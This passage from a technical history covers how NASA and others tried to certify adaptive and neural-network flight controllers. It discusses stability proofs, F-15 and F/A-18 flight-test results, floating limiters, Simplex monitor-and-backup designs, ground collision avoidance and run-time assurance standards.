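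Jacklin also objected that a Lyapunov proof gives no stability margin. For a fixed controller, engineers can state how much the gain or lag could increase before the aircraft became unstable, and regulators are used to such figures. An adaptive controller changes its gains continuously, so these figures have no agreed meaning for it. NASA proposed some substitutes in 2009, including a stability margin for adaptive systems, but in 2018 Nguyen still listed the lack of a margin as an unsolved problem. He added that some predictions based on Lyapunov theory were too conservative to be practical.

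NASA avoided much of this difficulty on its Space Launch System rocket by making the controller adapt less. A fixed-gain controller provides most of the control, and a simple adaptive part raises the overall gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA describes the design as having "direct ties to classical stability margins". Nguyen similarly recommended in 2018 using as few adaptive parameters as possible and starting them from predetermined values.

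Jacklin's remaining objection was that most engineers can't follow these proofs. An official who has to take a specialist's word for a proof may reasonably give it little weight. Better mathematics doesn't solve this, and a more general proof may be harder to follow.

### Letting a computer find the proof

Finding V used to take trial and error, but sum-of-squares methods turn much of the search into a routine calculation. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares, such as x² + 2xy + 2y² = (x + y)² + y², is never negative. A computer can search for a polynomial V such that both V and −V′ have this form, and anyone can check the resulting proof by multiplying out the squares. This partly answers the complaint about opacity, since an official can check the result without knowing how the computer found it.

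A barrier certificate uses a similar function to prove that a system never enters an unsafe region. The function B must be zero or negative at every permitted starting point, positive throughout the unsafe region, and never increasing along the way. In the scalar example with g = 1, suppose that k starts at 0, x starts between −1 and 1, and any deviation of 1.5 or more is unsafe. Then

B = x² + (k − 1)² − 2

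meets all three conditions, because B′ = 0. This gives what the Lyapunov proof did not, a guarantee that the deviation stays within a stated limit while the controller learns. But it works only because a = 1. If a were 2, B would increase, and the deviation could in fact reach 2.2. Jacklin's objection about the known model therefore applies fully here, and he made it against barrier certificates too. He noted that they also need a polynomial model of the aircraft and of the edge of the unsafe region.

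The size of the calculation is another obstacle. The motion of a rigid aircraft has twelve state variables, and searching for a fourth-degree polynomial in them involves a matrix with 91 rows. In a controller that learns, every weight is also a state variable, so adding just 50 weights increases the matrix to 2,016 rows.

In 2018 Nguyen used the gaps that Jacklin had listed ten years earlier to organise his account of what certification still lacked. He thought the lack of practical methods for analysing stability was perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive systems.

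Researchers have since put much of their effort into neural certificates. They train a neural network to serve as V or B, which removes the need for a polynomial, and then use a solver to check the conditions at every point in a chosen region. The trained certificate is a frozen network, so improvements in solvers for such networks also help this approach. The check still becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows, and it covers only the equations the engineers wrote down.

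## Flight tests of neural network control on NASA's F-15

Flight tests could show how a learning controller behaved with real delays and sensors and a pilot at the controls. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center began such tests in 1999 on a heavily modified F-15, in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The aircraft had canards, which are small control surfaces ahead of the wing, and computers that could simulate damage in flight. If a test went badly, the pilot could turn off the simulated damage and return to an ordinary controller.

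### The first generation: correcting a model of the aircraft

In the first design, the controller calculated its gains from an accurate description of the aircraft. A frozen network stored the aerodynamic data, such as how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of attack changes. Flight International reported 15 flights in four weeks, ending on 23 April 1999, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. NASA said the system had worked extremely well but overshot a little in pitch, and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy". NASA hoped that with a later version, the pilot would barely notice if any control surface failed.

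The team found the cause of the poor pitch handling only after the flights. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. Checking the network against more of the same data would not have exposed this mistake.

When NASA revived the programme in 2001, the team left the error in place to test the online-learning part. In flights in the summer of 2003, software estimated the aerodynamic values from the aircraft's motion, and an online-learning network stored the corrections. The team cut the number of estimated values from 26 to 13 because a pilot's commands move several control surfaces together, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish.

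To get cleaner data, the team used a 15-second automated manoeuvre that moved the control surfaces at different frequencies. In two runs, the corrections to the pitching effect of angle of attack were 0.0025 and 0.0024, each changing the stored value by more than half. The corrections for a vertical force were much less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030.

The controller never used these corrections in the 2003 flights; they were only recorded. When Williams put them into a simulation, the predicted pitch handling improved from acceptable to good. The flights are fair evidence that the software could find a known error, but they do not show what would have happened if the controller had used the corrections.

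### The second generation and its milestone

The controller that flew in 2006 used an online-learning network to adjust the commands directly and reduce the tracking error, without identifying what had changed in the aircraft. The section on stability proofs gives the network's adaptation law. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, lists three objectives: to reduce the jolt when a failure occurs, to make the aircraft follow its reference model again, and to reduce cross-coupling, in which a pitch command also causes roll or a roll command also causes pitch.

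The project also had a milestone set for Congress, which was to show that adaptation improved the aircraft's flying qualities by one level after a simulated failure. The levels come from the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate how hard a task is from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. Pilots rated pilot-induced oscillation on a separate scale, where 1 means no undesirable motion, 4 means an oscillation that does not grow, and 5 means one that grows when the pilot tries to control the aircraft tightly.

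For the main test, engineers locked the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. They locked it at trim, its position in steady flight, or at 2 or 4 degrees below that. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching force and a strong roll. The larger offsets caused a bigger initial jolt and left less travel in the other surfaces. Once the controller had rebalanced the aircraft, all three failures felt much the same in gentle flying.

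Two pilots then flew in formation at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They tested gross acquisition by moving out of position and quickly returning, then fine tracking by trying to hold the position exactly. They did this with no failure, with the failure alone, and with the failure and adaptation. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) gives the ratings below. Arrows show the change from adaptation off to adaptation on.

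| Left stabilator | Pilot | Gross acquisition | Fine tracking | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Working | B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Locked at trim, first flight | A | 6 (off only) | 5 (off only) | 4 (off only) |
| Locked at trim, later flight | A | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4, then 3 |
| Locked at trim | B | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 pitch, 7 roll | 4 → 2 pitch, 4 roll |
| Locked at −2° | A | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
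| Locked at −2° | B | 4 → 3 | 3 → 4 pitch, 7 roll | 2 → 2 pitch, 5 roll |
| Locked at −4° | A | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Locked at −4° | B | 4 → 4 | 3 → 4 pitch, 4 roll | 2 → 2 pitch, 2 roll |

A few ratings improved by a level, but Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent benefit. In the most impressive comparison, Pilot A's ratings improved from 6 and 5 on his first flight with the failure to 3 and 3 on a later flight with adaptation. By that later flight he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, so the controller had little left to improve, and he also gave 3 and 3 without adaptation.

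Part of this learning was unconscious. The pilot had begun to move the stick diagonally during a pitch task, which counteracted some of the coupling. Bomben and colleagues suggested that guest pilots should rate the severe failures without first practising on the mild ones. That would have been a fairer test of a system meant for emergencies, when the pilot has had no practice.

### The roll oscillation

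Pilots generally found that adaptation improved the pitch response in formation flying. With the stabilator locked at −2 degrees, Pilot A said adaptation made the aircraft feel less sluggish and more like the undamaged one. His impression matched the measurements. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the unwanted roll fell by about 30%. But Pilot B encountered a roll oscillation in two of his three tests with adaptation.

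To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes copied the network's final weights from each flight into a simplified model of the aircraft. They held the weights constant, then changed them one at a time. In both of Pilot B's bad cases, the aircraft's response to roll commands fell off sharply at around 4 to 5 radians per second, unlike a normal aircraft's.

The largest contributor was a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis. In the −2 degree case, it had reached 0.33. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look more normal but also brought back much of the unwanted pitching the weight had suppressed.

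Changing a second weight worked better. This weight adjusted the roll axis's own commands and had stopped at −0.15. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes moved it to its limit of −0.5, the roll response returned to what the designers wanted, with no apparent drawback.

The network had not made this change itself because its dead zones made it ignore small errors. Engineers had set these thresholds at 120% of the errors they observed in simulated, moderately aggressive manoeuvres with an undamaged aircraft. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and the roll errors stayed below the threshold even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would have helped in this case, but would also have made the network more sensitive to small errors in normal flight.

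Pilot A flew the same software with the same failures and had no such oscillation. The network learned from how each pilot flew, so the two pilots ended up with different controllers. Ground tests with one pilot's inputs could therefore miss a problem that another pilot would cause.

The effect of adaptation also depended on the task. When the pilots tried to keep a gun sight on an aircraft in a 3 g turn, adaptation often made the oscillation in pitch worse. With the stabilator locked at trim, Pilot B's oscillation rating worsened from 2 to 5 in pitch and improved from 2 to 1 in roll. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the network somewhat reduced coupling but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch.

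### A failure that the network handled better

The other simulated failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The canards normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft near neutral stability. Engineers multiplied this movement by a factor between 1 (no change) and −1.75 (reversed and enlarged). In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how close the control loop came to instability.

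| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, adaptation off | Gain margin, on | Phase margin, off | Phase margin, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

The gain margin here is how much the controller's response could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. At −1.5, a drop of about 18% would have caused instability without adaptation, compared with about 44% with it. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation. The added stability margin is the clearest benefit in the F-15 results, and it doesn't depend on a pilot's opinion.

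The network was also well suited to this failure, which mainly affected one axis and could be corrected by responding more strongly in that axis. The locked stabilator, by contrast, required the network to rebalance pitch and roll against each other.

However, Bosworth had to fix the network's weights to calculate the stability margins, so the margins describe a controller that has stopped learning. He used the average weights over the test manoeuvre, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. In flight, the weights did not settle, especially with the more severe failures. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights kept changing and the response became even stronger. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but with less margin against instability at high frequencies. The network had no measurement of stability margins, so it could respond to a shrinking margin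 only after oscillations had begun.

### The redesigned controller

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, traced many of the problems to the network's inputs. One input included the output of the ordinary error-correcting controller. The learning signal came from the same error that controller was correcting, so the input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, and the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction.

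Delay made this worse. Signals between the network and the flight computer arrived four or five cycles (about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds) late, so each pilot command produced an error that the network could not remove, and the weight grew in response. Eventually the aircraft would oscillate, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster. The weight limits and large dead zones had been there partly to contain this feedback.

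The redesigned controller no longer used that input. It had one dead zone for each axis, where the old design had a separate one for almost every input, and the roll threshold was 2 degrees per second. A decay term pulled unneeded weights back towards zero. The controller also learned more slowly when its inputs were large:

learning rate = G / (1 + BᵀRB)

G is the normal learning rate, B is the list of network inputs, and R sets how strongly each input slows the learning.

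With the left stabilator locked at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a series of banking manoeuvres was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, at least as large with the 2006 network, and about 7 with the new one. The average fine-tracking ratings in formation flying were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the 2006 network and 3 with the new one.

The redesign evidently fixed real faults, but those averages come from very few ratings. The 5, for example, averages Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's 7 for roll. The engineers had also studied this failure closely before they redesigned the controller, so its success is weaker evidence that it could handle failures they had not anticipated.

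### How NASA cleared the software to fly

*Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the project tried to use Lyapunov methods to determine stability, but the results were "not conclusive". To approve the flights, the team made sure the network could do only limited harm, rather than relying on the design's published Lyapunov proof.

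The network ran on a single research computer. The flight-critical software ran on four redundant computers, which checked the network's commands and could return the aircraft to its conventional controller. The team assumed the research computer might send the worst possible command at any moment because of a hardware fault, a programming error or bad learning.

Engineers still tested the network's software in the usual way. Larson and colleagues describe a test plan in which each requirement was a "shall" statement with its own procedure. A test conductor and a witness marked each result pass or fail, and every failure led to a discrepancy report. The team corrected some problems by changing settings, accepted others as minor, and gave the crew procedures for avoiding others. They also ran the same example in the original design tool, in the generated C code and on the flight hardware,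 and compared the outputs to check that translation had not altered the network.

These tests showed that the program did what its designers had specified. They couldn't cover everything it might learn, or even all of the roughly 450 test configurations that the cockpit controls allowed. The team tested only a small subset of those.

The safety monitors had to keep loads on the airframe below 80% of the design limit, and the pilots wanted no disengagement to change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. The first monitor switched the network off when a measurement such as acceleration, roll rate or angle of attack left its permitted range.

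In a simulation, engineers made the network suddenly command a full pitch-up. The monitor, which checked the aircraft's motion, tripped at 6 g. That was too late to prevent an overload, because the aircraft was already rotating, and it reached about 10.5 g. With a similar command in roll, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration didn't reach the monitor's limit.

The team therefore built a floating limiter, which checked the network's commands before they could move the aircraft. The limiter placed a window around the current command, and within that window the command could change at any speed. The window moved to keep the command near its centre, but only at a limited speed called the drift rate.

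The window of allowed commands moved with slow changes, such as rebalancing the aircraft after a failure. If a command changed too fast, it reached the edge of the window, where the limiter held it, stopped the network from learning, and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge too long, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller. It returned immediately if the command reached a fixed outer limit.

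For pitch, the timer allowed 0.1 seconds. The drift rate was 1 degree per second cubed when the network was first switched on, so the window hardly moved. If engineers then locked the stabilator at trim, the rate rose to 50 for three seconds and then to 90, allowing the network to compensate. In the simulated pitch-up, the floating limiter kept the excursion to about 2.3 g.

Engineers also simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a sudden full command half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If a condition exceeded the 80% load limit, they flew it only if further runs with recorded pilot inputs showed it to be safe. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

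Burken and Larson count 14 times the limiter switched the network off. In the slides *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, Bosworth attributed the safety disengagements up to 2007 to pilots flying very aggressively.

The limiter protected the aircraft from violent commands, but it did not check whether gentler commands were sensible. A network could make the aircraft prone to oscillation while staying within the window. The engineers had also chosen the drift rates separately for each type and size of failure, which they could do because they knew which failure they were about to simulate. An airliner's crew would not know this in advance.

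### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

In 2009, NASA asked industry, universities and other agencies to suggest further flight experiments. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues write in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* that one result was a search for simple but effective controllers that would be easier to verify. The work was part of the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which had promised in its 2007 plan to deliver validated design tools within about five years.

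The researchers added three adaptive controllers, one at a time, to a conventional controller on an F/A-18. The simplest in effect learned one number for pitch and another for roll. The second learned the same numbers but included extra terms to keep it from adapting too much. The most complex also learned a correction in each axis for disturbances such as coupling.

In one test, a simulated fault made the aircraft pitch when the pilot commanded a roll. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues found in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* that the most complex controller restored all three pilots' fine-tracking ratings to the level they had given the undamaged aircraft. With the left stabilator locked, all three adaptive controllers greatly reduced one pilot's roll-tracking error, but the ratings showed no clear trend. The other pilot gave every version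 the same fine-tracking ratings. This is a problem for the whole approach because the controllers learn by reducing tracking error, which does not always make the aircraft easier to fly.

Added complexity also caused new problems. NASA required that adaptation "do no harm", meaning that it should not significantly worsen how an undamaged aircraft flew. In a 2 g tracking task with no failure, the one pilot who tried all three controllers gave the most complex one a 5 for gross acquisition, which was worse than the Level 1 ratings for the other two.

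The second controller produced a severe roll oscillation when the simulated fault reduced the aircraft's roll damping, its natural resistance to rolling. The controller first learned exactly the right correction to cancel the fault. Then the air swirling off the lead aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on one side of the F/A-18, and the controller adapted to the resulting error. Its correction fell to zero, which brought the fault back, and then grew in the wrong direction until it had doubled the fault. The simplest controller had no significant side effects in these damping tests, but its benefits were small.

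Schaefer and colleagues concluded that designers had to trade performance against verification effort. In 2011, with the five-year plan nearly over, they still had no way to measure a controller's complexity or predict how much effort verifying it would take.

NASA's flight reports suggest several reasons why these controllers did not enter service, though they record no single decision to keep them out. The benefits varied with the failure, the task and the pilot, and pilots could often manage the aircraft without adaptation. Bomben and colleagues also acknowledged that the F-15 system had needed a lot of tuning, which they said "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". An airliner manufacturer would have had to pay for a long certification effort to gain an uncertain improvement in rare emergencies.

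Research continued on other vehicles. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky reported in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation* on flights of a small-scale transport aircraft with an adaptive addition to a conventional controller. Miller (2014) lists adaptive control for launch vehicles among the F/A-18's later projects in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)*. Those flights tested the Space Launch System's controller. Engineers amplified a natural vibration of the airframe until the control loop became unstable, and the adaptive controller suppressed the vibration.

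## Monitors and backup controllers in place of advance proof

The floating limiter let a learning network fly on NASA's F-15 even though nobody had proved what the network would learn. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had already developed a more general version of this idea, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple backup takes over before the machine reaches a state the backup couldn't recover it from. Engineers have to verify the backup and the switching logic, but not the complex controller.

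### Why the two controllers need not agree

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial computers without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement because the last change to its control software had shut everything down. Running the same program on three computers and taking a majority vote did not solve this, because the two old versions would outvote a single upgraded computer, while two upgraded computers with the same bug would outvote the old one.

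Sha and colleagues therefore let the controllers send different commands, as long as each kept the plant within the same safety limits. This also helps with a problem Jacklin raised for adaptive flight control in 2008. He wrote that safety-critical software should preferably include two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods. But two learning controllers might reach the same end state by different paths, so comparing them along the way would be meaningless. Simplex instead checks each controller against the safety limits.

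In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and could include any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. A pendulum falls quickly, so it is a demanding test of the switch, but its equations are much simpler and better known than a damaged aircraft's.

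Sha set out the general argument in a 2001 paper. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides that summarise the paper and share its title, gives a simple model in which reliability depends on a program's complexity C and the effort E spent on it:

reliability = e^(−C/E)

With complexity C = 1 and effort E = 10, one program works about 90% of the time. If three teams share the same effort, each program works only 74% of the time, and a majority vote is right 83% of the time even if the programs fail independently. If half the effort instead goes into the complex program and half into a backup one-tenth as complex, the complex program fails 18% of the time, the backup fails 2% of the time, and both fail together only 0.4% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the 0.4% assumes independent failures and a switch that always works.

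### How the switch works

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The fast program can reorder the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A short check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

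A flight controller is harder to check, because nobody may be able to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution was to check where the command would lead:

1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the aircraft would reach if it carried out the command.
3. If the backup could still recover from that state, the command goes through.
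4. If it could not, the monitor rejects the command and the backup takes control.

Engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup or the monitor, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. In the 1995 design, the backup could have a higher priority on the processor, so a runaway program couldn't use up the backup's computing time.

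Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. But Boeing had to get the normal controller certified too, so the 777 does not show that an unverified program can fly safely with a backup.

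Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, argued that the same technique could combine many other pairs of algorithms, keeping the safety of one and the features of the other.

### A stopping-distance calculation

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while recovery is still possible. Foo compares a monitor that switches only at the safety limit to a driver who brakes just before hitting a wall. How early the monitor should switch depends on how well the backup can recover the system.

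Suppose a car travels towards a wall at speed v. The backup can slow it by b metres per second every second, but takes T seconds to act. During that time, the complex controller might do the worst thing possible and accelerate at a. The monitor must switch while the distance to the wall is still at least

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the last is its braking distance. With v = 20 metres per second, T = 0.5 seconds and a = 3, the results are:

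| Backup's braking, b | Braking distance from 20 m/s | Latest safe switch point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 39 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 68 m |

The calculation requires only one fact about the complex controller, the most harm it could do in half a second, so the controller could be a neural network or a person. With the weaker brakes, the complex controller has to give up control 29 metres earlier, even if it was about to stop safely by itself.

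An aircraft has many more variables than a distance and a speed, so engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can bring the aircraft back without breaking any limit. Foo describes how Sha used a Lyapunov function to find this region. The function defines an ellipsoid, and a standard optimisation method finds the largest one that fits inside the limits. If the backup takes over while the aircraft's state is inside the ellipsoid, the state stays inside it and returns to the target.

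The Lyapunov proof therefore covers a simple controller with fixed gains, which avoids most of the trouble with learning. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises an earlier method for needing a Lyapunov function for the primary controller, since such functions are hard to find for controllers that learn. The paper focuses instead on a backup that recovers quickly, because a faster recovery lets the primary controller keep control for longer.

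Jacklin's objection that damage can invalidate the model still applies to the backup. If a fault halves the car's braking from 8 to 4 metres per second squared and the monitor still switches at 39 metres, the car hits the wall at about 15 metres per second. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) added a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model and can trigger the switch. They also replaced the ordinary backup with a fault-tolerant one, and showed that the system handled a class of physical failures as well as software failures. No backup, however, can recover an aircraft that has lost too much control.

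### NASA's Confidence Tool

A monitor could instead watch the learning. NASA's Ames Research Center built the Confidence Tool to estimate how uncertain a neural network's output was while the network was still adapting. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. The Bayesian approach gives a probability distribution over the weights, based on the data so far, and this implies a distribution over the output. In the usual textbook approximation, the variance of the output is

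σ² + gᵀSg

Here σ² comes from noise in the data, S describes the uncertainty in the weights, and g measures how strongly the output depends on each weight. The variance is large when the output depends strongly on weights that the data have not yet determined well.

Gupta and colleagues tried the tool in a simulation of the F-15 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The confidence interval around the network's output was narrow at first. It widened sharply when a canard failed and the pilot moved the stick back and forth, then narrowed as the network adapted to further commands. NASA also tested the tool on the F-15 itself. Jacklin's October 2006 slides showed that, with the left stabilator locked 2 degrees off, high confidence in the pitch axis coincided with small control errors. That was encouraging, but the result covered only pitch, and Pilot B's trouble with the same failure was an oscillation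 in roll.

Jacklin and colleagues suggested using the tool's output to stop and restart learning. They thought a modified version might also guarantee a maximum network error for certification. But they acknowledged that the tool could not distinguish a local solution from the best one overall. The textbook calculation measures how sharply the learning error rises around the current weights, so it can give a low variance even if much better weights exist elsewhere.

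The tool also could not show whether the aircraft was safe. A precise network output can make the aircraft oscillate, and a very uncertain output may do no harm if it is small. Jacklin described a more direct measurement that NASA had developed for the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle. Software added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands and calculated the stability margins from the response in flight. The results agreed well with a simulation. Jacklin proposed extending the method to adaptive controllers, although their gains might change during the measurement, since a single cycle at 3 radians per second takes about two seconds.

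### Checking each change before it takes effect

Pecheur had proposed verifying every adaptation on board before the controller used it, which was stricter than any of these monitors. No flight programme seems to have built this. On the F-15, a limiter constrained the network's commands, but nothing verified the network's new weights before they took effect.

Speed is one obstacle to on-board verification. A computer cycle on the F-15 took little more than a hundredth of a second, so if a network changes its weights every cycle, the verifier has to finish each proof in that time. Simplex only has to predict the aircraft's next state and check whether it lies in a region that engineers calculated before the flight.

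The closest working equivalent was the Simplex upgrade procedure of 1995. A new controller received live data and calculated commands, but the system did not use them. Once the output had settled, the upgrade manager switched control to the new controller and turned the old one off. This is a trial rather than a proof, and it suits occasional software replacements better than continuous learning. Because the new controller's commands have no effect during the trial, it can't reveal an oscillation that would arise only after the switch.

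### Ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide the best operational evidence for automatic takeover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. It starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The system prompts the pilot, takes over temporarily if the pilot does not respond, and then returns control, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

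Sha noted that the unverified component of a system can be a person, such as a patient who presses a button for more painkiller. In Auto GCAS, that component is the pilot. The system only has to check whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground, not whether the pilot is flying well.

Flight tests on an F-16 began in 2009, after nearly three decades of research, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures by autumn 2010. If these recoveries were a fair sample of emergencies, the failure rate was probably below 1 in 550, but test pilots choose their conditions and real emergencies may differ. More than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

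AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Some of these pilots would almost certainly have crashed without it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one, from an allied country, who lost consciousness in training before the system rolled his F-16 upright. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a working F-16 flies into the ground, the type of crash that causes 75% of F-16 deaths. The individual rescues are stronger evidence than this estimate, which comes from the system's developer.

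Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would also start fitting the technology to its Super Hornets and Growlers. According to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* ("A deal worth tens of millions of dollars"), Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes control of an F-16 when it is at risk of crashing.

In 2008, Jacklin cited an example from civil aviation, a Garmin autopilot on Cirrus aircraft that had a button for leveling the wings. The autopilot could recover from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The pilot decided when to press the button, and the FAA certified the function as part of the autopilot rather than as an adaptive controller.

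### A standard and the X-62A

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a general version of the approach as F3269 in 2017. The standard covers aircraft with a "complex function" that is hard to verify by conventional means. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour and switches to a recovery function when necessary. The 2017 edition dealt with unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 revision applies to aircraft more generally and has "run-time assurance" in its title. F3269 gives developers and regulators a common design, but a developer still has to show that a particular monitor and recovery function work.

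The US military has flown machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run the programme behind these flights since 2019. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reports more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026. MiGFlug sells rides in military jets, so its account is weaker evidence than an official test report. The company says the first dogfight between an AI-flown aircraft and a human-piloted F-16 took place in September 2023, and that the Air Force kept it secret until April 2024. In early 2026, an agent evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile, although the article's title calls the attack real.

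Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could disengage the agent with a switch, which MiGFlug says they never had to use. If the chance of needing the switch were the same on every flight, 60 flights without using it would suggest a chance below about 5% per flight. Civil certification requires far higher reliability, and the estimate also doesn't count interventions by any automatic limits. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, they would cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a person very little time to recognise a bad manoeuvre and take over.

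### Limits of monitors and backups

A monitor can enforce only what someone has specified. "Do not hit the ground" is easy to define, but "do not make the aircraft prone to oscillation" is much harder, and the F-15's limiter could miss gentle commands that made the aircraft oscillate more easily. Sha dealt with this by separating critical requirements from desirable ones and guaranteeing only the critical ones. This works for the sorting program, where correctness is critical and speed is desirable. But good handling may also be critical in a damaged aircraft, because the pilot can't land without controlling the oscillations.

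A backup controller also needs a safe state to return the system to, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop as a car can. The F-15's pilots could turn off the simulated damage, but after real damage the conventional controller might be unable to fly the aircraft. A more tolerant backup, such as the one in RSimplex, helps, but a backup becomes harder to verify as engineers make it more capable.

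Sensors impose another limit. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the system could observe the state of the plant. If the car's sensors reach only 50 metres ahead, it must travel slowly enough to stop within that distance. With half a second's delay and no further acceleration, the limit is about 25 metres per second with the stronger brakes and 18 with the weaker ones. Similarly, a terrain map doesn't help the car avoid an obstacle that is missing from it. Foo adds that engineers often have no precise model of a chemical plant, so they may have to find the recovery region by experiment.

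Engineers can allow for poor sensors or a doubtful model by switching to the backup earlier, but this causes more false alarms. If the backup takes over whenever the learned controller does something unusual, the learned controller provides little benefit. Foo argues that a backup designed for stability usually has a larger safe region than the complex controller, so it rarely interferes. This is less likely to hold for a fighter, which gains an advantage from flying close to its limits. Auto GCAS reduces unnecessary takeovers by waiting until the last instant. It can wait because its designers know how the aircraft will respond to a recovery and have a map of the ground. If either were uncertain, the system would have to act earlier.

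## How autonomous spacecraft were checked and operated after 1999

Spacecraft engineers also relied on layers of protection instead of proof. Pecheur had written around 2000 that mathematical verification could become the key enabling factor for autonomy, but NASA didn't wait for it. In January 2004, less than five years after the Remote Agent stopped in flight, an AI planner began scheduling an Earth satellite's work. Engineers had checked the planner mainly with tests and reviews.

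### Earth Observing-1

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software was on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in January 2004, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. It searched the satellite's own images for events on the ground, such as the volcanoes, floods and melting snow mentioned in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues. When it found an event, its planner could change the schedule to take more pictures. The software could also send only the most valuable data to Earth.

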